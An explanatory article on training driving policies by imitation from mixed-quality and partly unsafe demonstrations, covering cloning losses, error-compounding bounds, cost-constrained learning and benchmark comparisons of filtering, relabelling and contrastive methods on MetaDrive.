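# Learning to drive from mixed-quality and partly unsafe demonstrations

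## Cloning human driving and what unsafe data does to it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying recorded examples. In automated driving the examples are recorded drives, and training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into steering and speed, or into a planned path for the next few seconds. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, treats the recorded driver's action as the right answer and trains the policy to reproduce it. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN network learned to steer this way in the late 1980s. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) still calls imitation the standard approach to end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving plan. A large part of the reason is that practice in a sufficiently faithful simulator remains expensive, as *Designing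 Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out, while ordinary cars produce logs every day.

But the drivers in these logs do not always follow the rules. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) checked whether drivers in the Waymo Open Motion dataset followed the rule of thumb of staying three seconds behind the car in front. The dataset contains over 100,000 twenty-second recordings from six American cities. Only a little over half of the drivers strictly kept that distance. Drivers followed speed limits more often. Among vehicles travelling at 80% of the limit or more, drivers kept strictly to it in over 60% of cases and rarely exceeded it by more than a quarter.

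Serious danger is much rarer, and harder to measure. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, counted road users who crossed fixed thresholds in several datasets. In Argoverse 2's training data, 6.3% went faster than 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and 0.4% came within two seconds of a projected collision. In nuPlan, 1.3% crossed the speed threshold and almost none crossed the collision threshold. Some of the recorded violations reflect bad measurement rather than bad driving. The Lyft dataset contains vehicles apparently doing almost 100 metres per second, and using a single speed threshold for every road flags lawful drivers on fast roads.

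What counts as unsafe is also partly a choice. In its *Article 39* dashboard, a submission for European approval of its driver-assistance system, Tesla describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. An engineer who deletes every drive above the limit and one who wants the car to keep up with traffic will build different training sets from the same log.

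### The cloning loss, and an amber light

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one drive, or in one segment of it. The state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby cars and the colour of the traffic light; the action might be an acceleration and a steering angle. A demonstration is a trajectory that the policy learns from. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The usual loss, as Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, set it out, is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

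L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs of state and action. If the policy gave probability 0.8 to what the driver did, that pair adds 0.22 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the pair adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network to make the average as low as possible. The formula does not depend on what happened next, so a pair from half a second before a crash has the same weight as a pair from an empty road.

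Suppose each of 100 drivers is travelling at 14 metres per second, 35 metres from a stop line, when the light turns amber for three seconds. Eighty brake at 3 m/s² and stop just short of the line. Twenty accelerate at 2 m/s² and cross it after 2.2 seconds, still on amber, but by then at 66 km/h. Let p be the probability that the cloned policy assigns to accelerating. Its average loss is −0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.2. A perfect clone therefore accelerates through one such light in five, and over a journey with five of them the chance that it does so at least once is 67%. Data from ten thousand drivers who split the same way would not help, because the loss would still be lowest at p = 0.2.

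A policy that outputs one number and trains on squared error learns the mean acceleration, here 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2 m/s², which none of the hundred drivers chose. If the car holds this gentle braking, it reaches the line after 3.3 seconds, when the light has just turned red, and stops about 14 metres beyond it, inside the junction. The average plan fails even though each group's own plan more or less worked. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes this mode averaging as a limitation of all planners trained by regression.

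The clone's behavior depends on the choice of loss. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used absolute error instead, because it tracks driving performance better. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so in this example the clone would always brake. If sixty of the hundred drivers had accelerated, it would always accelerate.

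Many recent policies avoid averaging by producing several candidate paths or a whole distribution over actions. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a policy of this type beat the previous best on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions determine what it observes next. That is a real gain, but it does not address the 20%, because a network that represents the range of human driving more accurately will also reproduce the bad driving more accurately.

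### Reward, cost and threshold

To say that some of the data is unsafe, one needs a quantity that the cloning loss lacks. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how the state changes after each action (how the traffic moves on, for instance) and a reward at each step, such as metres of progress towards the destination. The constrained version adds a cost at each step: say, 1 for a collision, 1 for leaving the road, 1 for each second above the speed limit. Write R(τ) for the total reward along a trajectory τ and C(τ) for its total cost. The problem, in the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is

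maximise the expected value of R(τ), subject to the expected value of C(τ) ≤ κ

where κ is the cost threshold, the most that the designer will allow. The constraint applies to an average, which is weaker than it looks. With κ = 1, a policy that makes nine faultless drives and one drive with a cost of 10 satisfies it. And with the costs above, a collision weighs no more than a second of mild speeding, unless the designer makes it weigh more.

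Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, fit cloning into this framework. Driving logs seldom contain a reward, but if the recorded drivers reached their destinations, staying close to their behaviour is a fair substitute for earning reward. The problem is then to minimise the cloning loss while keeping expected cost below the threshold. Without that constraint, this is ordinary cloning, which is safe only if the demonstrators drove safely.

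Liu and colleagues also recommend plotting each recorded trajectory by total cost and total reward, which separates two kinds of bad data: unsafe driving and driving that is safe but poor. A driver who jumps a red light and arrives early has high reward and high cost. A driver who sits at a roundabout through six usable gaps, or pumps the brake all the way down a hill, is driving poorly but safely, and has low reward and little or no cost.

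Unsafe demonstrations need to be distinguished from merely suboptimal ones because the obvious remedy for one fault makes the other worse. Ranking drives by how quickly they reach the destination favors running red lights, while ranking them by safety alone favors staying parked. Liu and colleagues call the fast but unsafe trajectories "tempting but risky". *SafeMIL* (2025) therefore treats learning from unsafe demonstrations and learning from suboptimal ones as separate problems.

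Poor data can still do harm indirectly, by making the demonstrator hard to copy. Belkhale and colleagues list pauses, noisy actions and inconsistent strategies among the causes, and they found that less consistent actions often went with worse policies in several datasets of human demonstrations. A policy that copies badly makes more errors, and those errors compound as the car moves.

### How small errors compound

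In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer on one example does not affect the next example, but a driving policy's actions affect what it observes next. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, it next observes the road from that position, a view that careful drivers seldom recorded, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the driver's, measured in the states that the driver visited. Let T be the number of steps (the horizon), and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Then

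total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the driver + T²ε

If ε = 0.001 and the car makes ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has T = 100 steps. If errors stayed isolated, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound allows an extra cost of 10, a hundred times as much. The chance of at least one mistake is at most 0.1. In the worst case, that mistake puts the car somewhere no driver has been, and it goes wrong at every remaining step, up to 100 of them, which gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds raises the bound to 40.

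For some constructed problems the extra cost does grow this way, so no tighter bound holds in general. On real roads, drivers can usually recover from small errors, such as being ten centimetres off their line. Suppose that a competent driver, taking over after any single error, could correct it at an extra cost of at most u. If one also measures ε in the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound falls to uTε. With u = 5 and the numbers above, that is 0.5 instead of 10.

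Ross and colleagues introduced the DAgger algorithm to get a low error rate in those states. The policy drives, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and training restarts with the new pairs added to the dataset. But this requires an available expert and somewhere to let an unfinished policy drive. Offline learning, in which the policy trains on a fixed dataset and does no driving until training ends, has neither.

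Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) report in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* that, on highways, cloned models of general driving predicted accurately for a few seconds at most, and that their accumulating errors could lead to off-road driving or a collision. Datasets rarely show what people do in such situations.

*SAFER* (2026) observes that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections either. Cleaning a driving log by deleting a drive with a near miss, for example, removes the hard braking that ended it along with the tailgating that caused it.

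### What later theory changed

For about a decade the T² bound was the standard argument against pure cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for cloning with the log-likelihood loss. The older analysis bounds the average error per step and then multiplies by the horizon. Theirs bounds the chance that policy and driver disagree anywhere in a whole drive. Until the first disagreement the two are on the same drive, so it makes no difference whether one measures that chance along the driver's trajectories or the policy's, and the drift into new states adds no further factor. With n recorded drives, the loss of reward is at most of the order of

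R × log|Π| / n

where R is here the largest total reward that a drive can earn and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, a measure of how complicated the network is. The older bound is larger by a factor of T, so by 100 for the ten-second drive. If reward builds up at every step, R itself grows with T, and the dependence on the horizon is linear instead of quadratic.

The result depends on several conditions, most of which human driving may not meet. The driver must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state, but the hundred drivers at the amber light, taken as one demonstrator, are stochastic. Foster and colleagues prove that with stochastic demonstrators, the number of drives needed can again grow with the square of the horizon when reward builds up at each step. The learner's class of policies must also contain the driver's rule, which is doubtful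 when the driver has eyes, ears and mirrors and the learner has a front camera. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that errors may grow with the horizon more because this condition fails than because data is scarce.

A network can match a driver's choice between "brake" and "go" exactly, but not a steering angle, which is continuous. Counting disagreements is therefore no use for steering. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator in this setting can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. This too is a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained policies on a simulated walking task with continuous actions and saw no growth in error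 with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that demonstrations covering a wider spread of states help, as do policies that commit to several actions at a time and diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

All these bounds compare the policy with its demonstrator, so a policy that copies a tailgater perfectly has a shortfall of zero even though it tailgates. For mixed-quality data, it is more relevant to compare the policy with the driver one would like to have recorded. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse that case in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. In their model, a draw from some noise distribution replaces a good demonstrator's action with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to match the clean demonstrator using only the noisy trajectories. In the worst case, the number of trajectories it needs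 grows like (1 − η) to the power −T, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that multiplies the requirement by about 2.7 when η is 1%, by 170 when it is 5%, and by 38,000 when it is 10%. The share of drives without any noisy actions shrinks at the same rate.

Those figures are not a forecast for cars, because Sriraman and colleagues had mainly language models in mind, and a driver's lapses come in bouts, often recognisable ones, rather than independently every tenth of a second. But the learner in their proof fails even though it is given how often the noise occurs and what it looks like on average. It fails because it cannot identify which actions were bad, which is a good argument for labelling them.

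### Four treatments

Given some way of telling safe driving from unsafe, researchers can do four things with the unsafe part.

- Filter it: discard the unsafe trajectories before training, as in safe behaviour cloning (BC-Safe), which keeps only trajectories whose total cost is within the threshold.
- Weight it: leave everything in, but let each sample or trajectory count in proportion to its judged quality or safety.
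- Correct it: keep the situation and replace or constrain the driver's action, for example with a rule about following distance.
- Use it as negative examples: train the policy to make the recorded unsafe actions less likely.

Each depends on the label, and a label based only on how the drive ended will pass a reckless driver who was lucky.

Sudhakar and colleagues at Qualcomm tested weighting in practice, although they weighted samples by rarity, not safety. Most frames in a log show a car cruising in its lane, so hard braking and pulling away contribute little to an average loss. They gave such samples up to fifteen times the weight, and also trained the network to recognise traffic lights and stop lines. With both changes, the share of red lights on recorded drives at which the predicted path overshot the stop line fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. The share of green lights at which the policy wrongly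 stopped rose from 3.2% to 3.9%, but the weights do not seem to be the cause, because the share was 4.0% with the traffic-light and stop-line training alone. The policy also predicted the driver's path more accurately with both changes than with either alone.

### Three ways safety can fail to carry over

Suppose the treatment works, and every remaining demonstration is safe. The policy may still be dangerous, for reasons that call for different remedies.

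A policy trained on filtered data may drift into states missing from that data. If every driver in the filtered data kept three seconds behind the car in front, the policy has no example of what to do at one second. Sooner or later a small error, or a car cutting in, will leave it that close. Having little unsafe driving in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving on the road, and strict filtering can widen the gap between the two.

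A policy may meet situations in use that differ from those in its training data, such as another town, heavier traffic or rain. This difference is called distribution shift. Codevilla and colleagues tested for it in the CARLA simulator with demonstrations that were about as clean as possible, from a program that could read the simulator's internal state and never crashed or broke a traffic rule. They trained policies in one town and tested them there, in a second town and in new weather. No method they tried coped reliably with dense traffic.

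They also found that policies learned to take the right action for the wrong reason. A car standing still in the data, usually at a red light, nearly always stays still for the next moment, so the policy associates low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. Such a shortcut can go unnoticed as long as the traffic resembles the training data.

The learner may also differ from the demonstrator in vehicle, sensors, goals or driving behaviour. A following distance that is safe for a light car with new brakes may be too short for a loaded van. CARLA's expert programs create a similar problem with sensors. The expert can locate a pedestrian behind a parked lorry and slows down, but the learner's camera shows only the lorry. Nothing in the learner's camera images explains the braking, so the learner can at best brake at some lorries some of the time.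 More drives from the same expert will not supply the missing information.

A closed-loop test on the training roads will reveal drift, but it doesn't measure how the policy performs in new surroundings. It will often also reveal a mismatch between the policy's inputs or vehicle and the demonstrator's, though the resulting errors can look just like drift. One way to tell the two apart is to give the policy the demonstrator's inputs and vehicle and see whether the errors persist.

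## Keeping only the safe trajectories in the MetaDrive simulator

Trajectory filtering needs only a total cost for each recorded trajectory and a threshold. Liu and colleagues provide both in DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of 38 datasets for offline learning under a cost limit. Nine of the datasets come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and contain 1,000 trajectories each. Their tasks combine three levels of road difficulty (easy, medium and hard) with three levels of traffic density (sparse, mean and dense), so "hardsparse" is a difficult road with little traffic. At each step, the policy receives 261 numbers describing the car and its surroundings and outputs two, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. Each drive lasts at most 1,000 steps.

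### Where the 9,000 drives came from

Liu and colleagues generated all the trajectories with trained policies rather than human drivers. They trained the policies by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in the simulator, using algorithms that maximize reward while keeping cost under a limit. Several of these algorithms subtract a penalty for each unit of cost and raise the penalty whenever the policy exceeds its limit. The team gradually raised or lowered the limit during training to produce policies ranging from timid to reckless. For MetaDrive, they also varied the aggressiveness of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car.

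They then pooled the recorded trajectories, plotted total cost against total reward, and removed some from the crowded regions so that the rest covered the plot more evenly. Cost came from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. The highest total cost was 85 on the easy and hard roads and 50 on the medium ones.

The thinning makes this a harsher test of filtering than an ordinary traffic log. Dangerous driving is rare in real logs, so a filter would remove few trajectories. Here, if costs were spread evenly from 0 to 85, a threshold of 10 would keep about 120 of the 1,000 trajectories, and a threshold of 40 would keep about 470.

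### Normalised reward and cost

Liu and colleagues put the reward R of a tested policy on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

If the worst recorded drive earned 20 and the best 220, a policy that earns 56 scores 0.18. Cost they simply divide by the threshold:

normalised cost = C / κ

A score above 1 is over the limit. When the threshold is zero, a small constant is added to both C and κ, but the MetaDrive thresholds were 10, 20 and 40. Each published figure averages over all three thresholds, with three training runs per threshold and 20 test drives per run, for a total of 180 drives.

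Because of this averaging, a policy can count as safe even if it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. A policy with a cost of 15 per drive scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the three thresholds, for an average of 0.875, which counts as safe.

The tests were closed-loop and used the same simulator and tasks that produced the data. Liu and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by letting trained policies drive in the simulator, to show every method at its best. A team with only logged data could not have tuned the settings this way.

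### Cloning everything and cloning the safe part

BC-All is behaviour cloning on all 1,000 trajectories of a task. BC-Safe clones only the safe ones, so it needs a separate policy for each threshold. These are the results in the 2024 journal version of the benchmark, reward first and cost second:

| Task | BC-All | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| easysparse | 0.17 / 1.54 | 0.11 / 0.21 |
| easymean | 0.43 / 2.82 | 0.04 / 0.29 |
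| easydense | 0.27 / 1.94 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| mediumsparse | 0.83 / 3.34 | 0.33 / 0.30 |
| mediummean | 0.77 / 2.53 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| mediumdense | 0.45 / 1.47 | 0.24 / 0.17 |
| hardsparse | 0.42 / 1.80 | 0.17 / 3.25 |
| hardmean | 0.20 / 1.77 | 0.13 / 0.40 |
| harddense | 0.20 / 1.33 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| **Average** | **0.42 / 2.06** | **0.18 / 0.58** |

BC-All broke the limit on every task. Its training ignores the threshold, so its cost per drive should have been roughly the same at all three thresholds. If so, its average of 2.06 corresponds to a cost of about 35, which is far over the limits of 10 and 20 but just inside the limit of 40.

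Filtering brought the cost within the limit on every task except hardsparse. On the other eight tasks, the average cost of BC-Safe was 0.24, well within the limit. But the policy also lost more than half of the reward. On easymean, the reward fell from 0.43 to 0.04, barely better than that of the worst drive in the dataset.

Some of the safety may come from not getting very far, since a car that covers little road has few chances to hit anything. CPQ, another method in the benchmark, is an extreme example. It estimates the future reward and cost of each action and penalises the unsafe ones. It had the lowest average cost of any method on MetaDrive, 0.06, but its average reward was −0.06, slightly below that of the worst recorded drive.

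### The task on which filtering backfired

On hardsparse, cloning only the safe drives (BC-Safe) instead of all of them raised the cost from 1.80 to 3.25 and cut the reward by more than half.

The figure has been easy to miss. In an appendix to the 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that BC-Safe's cost stays below 1 "across all tasks", but the accompanying table shows it above 1 on seven of the 38 tasks. In the journal version, they claim only that BC-Safe meets most of the safety requirements. The preprint's main table also gives BC-Safe an average MetaDrive cost of 1.20 rather than 0.58, because it averages only three of the nine tasks, including hardsparse. The two versions agree on the results for individual tasks.

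Liu and colleagues do not explain the failure. The road is probably not the whole reason, since BC-Safe stayed within the limit on the same grade of road with more traffic. A single unusual run also seems unlikely to be the cause, because the reported spread around 3.25 is only 0.1. But 3.25 is an average over three thresholds, and one very bad policy could account for most of it. For example, normalised costs of 8.5, 0.6 and 0.6 would give nearly the same average. If so, the strictest threshold is the most likely cause, because it leaves the least data.

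### What filtering throws away

Filtering out whole trajectories removes much more than the violations. Suppose each violation lasts one step and adds 1 to a trajectory's cost, and the filter discards any trajectory with a cost above 10. It would then discard a 1,000-step drive with eleven violations, including the 989 steps without one. This leaves the policy with fewer examples of all kinds of driving, including ordinary cornering.

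The loss is also uneven. The filtered data will still contain plenty of empty straights, where careful and reckless drivers do much the same thing. The filter first removes states near hazards, such as a car half a metre from the edge of a bend or closing quickly on a slower one, because these occur mostly in drives that also had a high cost. The result is a loss of coverage, meaning that the remaining data no longer shows what to do in some of the states that the policy will reach.

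Discarding unsafe drives also discards the recoveries in them. Deleting a near miss removes the braking that ended it, and if a drive exceeded the threshold because the car ran onto the verge, the car's smooth return to the road is lost too.

Filtering also leaves some bad driving in the training data. With a threshold of 40, a drive with 39 violations counts as safe, and BC-Safe imitates all 39. A lower threshold removes more violations but reduces coverage, so no threshold solves both problems.

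Filtering by cost also keeps driving that is safe but poor, and behavior cloning gives a crawl along an empty road the same weight as a fast, faultless drive. Missing data does not account for all of BC-Safe's low reward, as the methods described below show.

### Tests with thinned, skewed and mislabelled data

Liu and colleagues examined some of these effects by deliberately altering the datasets, but only for the robot tasks in the benchmark's other two simulator suites, Bullet Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium. In these tasks, simple cars, drones and legged robots run, circle or push objects. It is unclear how far the results apply to MetaDrive.

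In one test, the researchers removed trajectories from across the whole dataset. Most methods had lower safety costs with more training data, which fits the idea that shrinking a dataset is itself a safety risk.

In another experiment, they removed trajectories selectively. They first deleted the higher-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the cost range, so nearly all the remaining high-reward trajectories broke the rules. On the Bullet tasks, policies trained on this "tempting" data tended to have high rewards and high costs. Deleting the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half instead tended to make the policies safer. The results therefore depend on which trajectories are missing as well as how many.

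Finally, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels. They relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as "lucky" ones, with a cost below the threshold and a high reward, but left the unsafe actions unchanged. Some methods, including CPQ, performed drastically worse on the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

Even a small share of wrong labels can let a large share of bad data through a filter. If 800 of 1,000 drives are unsafe and 10% of those are falsely labeled safe, 80 unsafe drives join the 200 safe ones, and 29% of the data BC-Safe imitates is unsafe. The same thing happens in real logs without anyone falsifying a label, because reckless drivers who get lucky are recorded as safe.

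### Using the recorded costs for more than a filter

BC-Safe uses the recorded cost only to decide whether to keep a trajectory. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues included in their comparison, trains on every trajectory and uses the cost value itself. A transformer is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, and here each step of the sequence consists of the reward still to come in that drive, the cost still to come, the state and the action. Training is behaviour cloning with the remaining reward and cost as extra inputs, so the network learns what drivers did when they went on to earn, say, 150 more reward and incur 5 more cost.

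When the trained network is driving, the future reward and cost are unknown, so the user supplies a target reward and a cost budget. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from these two values. Reckless drives stay in the training data, labelled with large cost budgets. One trained network can also serve several cost thresholds, whereas BC-Safe needs retraining for each.

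On MetaDrive, the CDT averaged a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 0.80, matching the reward of BC-All at well under half its cost. But it exceeded the cost limit on two of the nine tasks, mediumsparse (1.10) and mediumdense (2.41), which were also the two where its reward was highest. Its reward on the other seven averaged 0.29.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to how the user specifies safety. The CDT treats the cost budget as a value to match, like the reward target, although the budget is meant as an upper limit. Given a budget of 20, it relies on training drives with a cost of about 20. There may be few of these, and they are so close to the limit that a small error can exceed it. Drives with no cost also meet the budget, but the network has learned to associate them with a budget of 0.

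Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), changes the labels. It first discards the trajectories over the threshold, just as BC-Safe does, and then raises the cost still to come in each remaining drive by a constant:

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + (κ − C)

where C is the drive's total cost. With κ = 20, a drive that cost 5 used to start with a cost-to-go of 5 and end at 0. Now it starts at 20 and ends at 15. A faultless drive stays at 20 throughout. Every safe drive therefore becomes an example of what to do with a budget of 20, and the reward label still separates the brisk ones from the slow ones. Su and colleagues also changed how the network encodes the order of the steps.

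B2R averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.62 on MetaDrive and stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. On hardsparse, its reward was 0.51 and its cost was 0.48. B2R is the most informative method to compare with BC-Safe because, for any given threshold, both learn from the same trajectories. The safe trajectories on hardsparse therefore contained enough information to drive that road safely, but plain cloning failed to learn it. B2R also has a larger network and observes the recent past as well as the present, so its advantage cannot be credited to relabelling alone. When Su and colleagues removed the relabelling, though, costs rose on nearly all of the nine DSRL tasks they tried, while rewards stayed the same.

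When they also tried leaving out the filter, costs rose markedly, and hardsparse was one of the tasks where the effect was strongest. Filtering has the drawback of reducing coverage, but in this case keeping the unsafe drives did more harm than removing them.

B2R's mathematical guarantee is weak at this scale, so the case for the method rests on its test results. It guarantees that the probability of staying within the cost limit is at least 1 − exp(−m² / 2Hc²), where m is the safety margin left after prediction errors, H is the number of steps and c is the largest cost of a single step. With a limit of 10, drives of 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, this lower bound is about 5%, even if the margin equals the entire limit.

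### Learning from the contrast between good and bad drives

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) uses the unsafe drives as examples of what to avoid. Its method, TraC, first trains a reference policy π_ref by behavior cloning on the whole dataset. On MetaDrive, it then labels the quarter of the safe drives with the highest rewards as desirable and every unsafe drive as undesirable. The other safe drives influence the result only through the reference policy.

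The policy π then trains as a classifier of trajectories. Its score for a trajectory τ is

ψ(τ) = α Σ log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

summed over the steps, with α = 0.2 on MetaDrive. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference to do what that driver did. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the drive is desirable, and training pushes this probability up for desirable drives and down for undesirable ones. If the new policy makes each action in a ten-step stretch twice as likely as the reference did, the score is 0.2 × 10 × log 2 = 1.39 and the probability 0.80. If it makes each action half as likely, the probability is 0.20.

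The sigmoid is there for stability, because it makes the push against unsafe actions fade once the classifier is confident. Reversing the sign of the cloning loss could also make those actions less likely, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering their probability indefinitely, to the detriment of everything else.

In Gong and colleagues' tests, TraC averaged a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55, and its cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. On hardsparse, its reward was 0.43 and its cost 0.64. In a separate experiment on three tasks, they trained on only the desirable drives or only the undesirable ones. Training on the desirable drives gave high rewards and fairly low costs, while training on the undesirable ones gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because examples of what to avoid don't show what to do instead. Using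 both worked best. Much of the improvement over BC-Safe may therefore come from selecting more carefully which safe drives to copy, with the unsafe drives improving the results further.

The reference policy also matters. Without the initial cloning, the average reward on the eight Bullet tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

| Method | Trajectories used | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
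|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | all | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0 of 9 |
| BC-Safe | safe only | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |
| CDT | all | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |
| TraC, tested by Gong and colleagues | all, then the best safe ones against the unsafe | 0.53 | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |
| TraC, tested by Su and colleagues | the same | 0.35 | 0.05 | 9 of 9 |
| B2R | safe only | 0.72 | 0.62 | 9 of 9 |

The two rows for TraC are a reason to be careful about ranking these methods. Su and colleagues report much more cautious driving from TraC than its inventors do, with a cost of 0.05 instead of 0.55. The two reported rewards for TraC differ by 0.18, almost as much as the 0.19 gap between B2R and TraC on the inventors' figures. B2R has the highest reward either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

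All of these methods also depend on a cost that the simulator recorded exactly at every step. Ordinary logs of human driving don't include this cost, so someone has to infer it.

### Judging single steps

More recently, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, judge individual states rather than whole drives. They call a state feasible if some way of driving on from it avoids every future violation. For example, a car moving at moderate speed is in a feasible state 40 metres behind a stationary lorry, but not at five metres, where the driver can no longer avoid hitting it.

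Their method, FOCAL, uses the recorded costs to estimate how bad the worst future violation will be after each action. Training moves the policy towards higher reward where a state looks feasible and the recorded action keeps it feasible, and towards a smaller violation where one already looks unavoidable. In both cases the policy must stay close to the recorded driver's actions. FOCAL leaves out steps where a driver in a feasible state took an action that looks unsafe.

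FOCAL still filters the data, but it removes individual moments rather than whole trajectories. If a driver brakes too late for a bend and slides off the road, FOCAL removes the late decision but can keep the good driving before it and the attempt to limit the damage afterwards. This directly addresses the loss of coverage. When driving, FOCAL also becomes more conservative as the car gets closer to an estimated violation, by choosing among more typical actions.

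Liu and colleagues found that methods which estimate future cost were either too reckless or too cautious, because a small error in the estimate can put a policy on the wrong side of the cost limit. On MetaDrive, for example, BCQ-Lag had a cost of 2.05, while CPQ hardly drove at all. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested it on, and that its rewards matched or exceeded those of the methods they compared it with.

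## Scoring unlabelled drives from a few labelled ones

Nobody rates every tenth of a second of ordinary driving, but a fleet operator can ask an instructor to pick out a dozen good drives, or can collect a few dozen that ended in fines, complaints or crashes. Several methods use a small labelled set like this to score the unreviewed drives.

The errors a scoring method is likely to make depend on whether the labelled drives are good or bad examples. With good examples, it tends to give low scores to anything unfamiliar, including harmless driving. Bad examples cover only some of the things that can go wrong, so the method tends to miss dangers they don't include.

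### Leverage from a few good drives

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, start from a few good drives and train an autoencoder on the states in them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from those numbers. The reconstruction is accurate for states like those in the training data and poor for unfamiliar ones. If r is the reconstruction error for a recorded state, the state's score, which Lee and colleagues call its leverage, is

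leverage = (r_max − r) / (r_max − r_min)

When errors range from 0.1 to 2.1, a state with an error of 0.5 has a leverage of 0.8. The autoencoder's input contains no actions, so a violent swerve affects the score only through the states that follow it. A second version of the method takes two consecutive states as input to capture the effect of the action between them.

The policy then learns by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It drives, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its driving from the labelled drives. The policy earns a reward for driving that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's, and Lee and colleagues add a term for leverage:

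reward = −log D(s, a) + η × LCoR(s)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the policy. LCoR is a weighted average of the recorded states' leverage, with more weight on states closer to s. For example, if only two recorded states are close enough to matter, one with leverage 0.9 and weight 1 and the other with leverage 0.3 and weight 1/3, then LCoR is (0.9 + 0.1) / (4/3) = 0.75. The factor η shrinks during training, so the leverage term matters most early on, when the discriminator is still unreliable.

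The policy has to drive while it learns, so this is not offline learning, and a full-size car could not safely train this way on public roads. But computing the leverage score requires no driving, and the score could instead serve as a weight in behaviour cloning.

### Results on a simulated track and a radio-controlled car

In the racing simulator TORCS, Lee and colleagues used up to 1,200 labelled pairs of state and action, together with 48,000 unlabelled pairs. Half of the unlabelled pairs came from a well-trained policy and half from an under-trained one. These are the scores as a fraction of a perfect score, averaged over three training runs:

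| Labelled pairs | GAIL, labelled data only | GAIL, all data | Leverage, one state | Leverage, two states | MixGAIL, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 600 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 1,200 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

MixGAIL, an earlier method, learns from good and bad drives but needs to know which is which, so in this test it received the correct label for every pair. With 300 or more labelled pairs, the inferred scores were about as useful as the true labels. An expert drive averages 2,400 pairs, so 600 pairs is a quarter of one drive. With 100 labelled pairs, the method using inferred scores did badly. Lee and colleagues suggest that so much good driving is then unfamiliar to the autoencoder that it reconstructs even good driving poorly.

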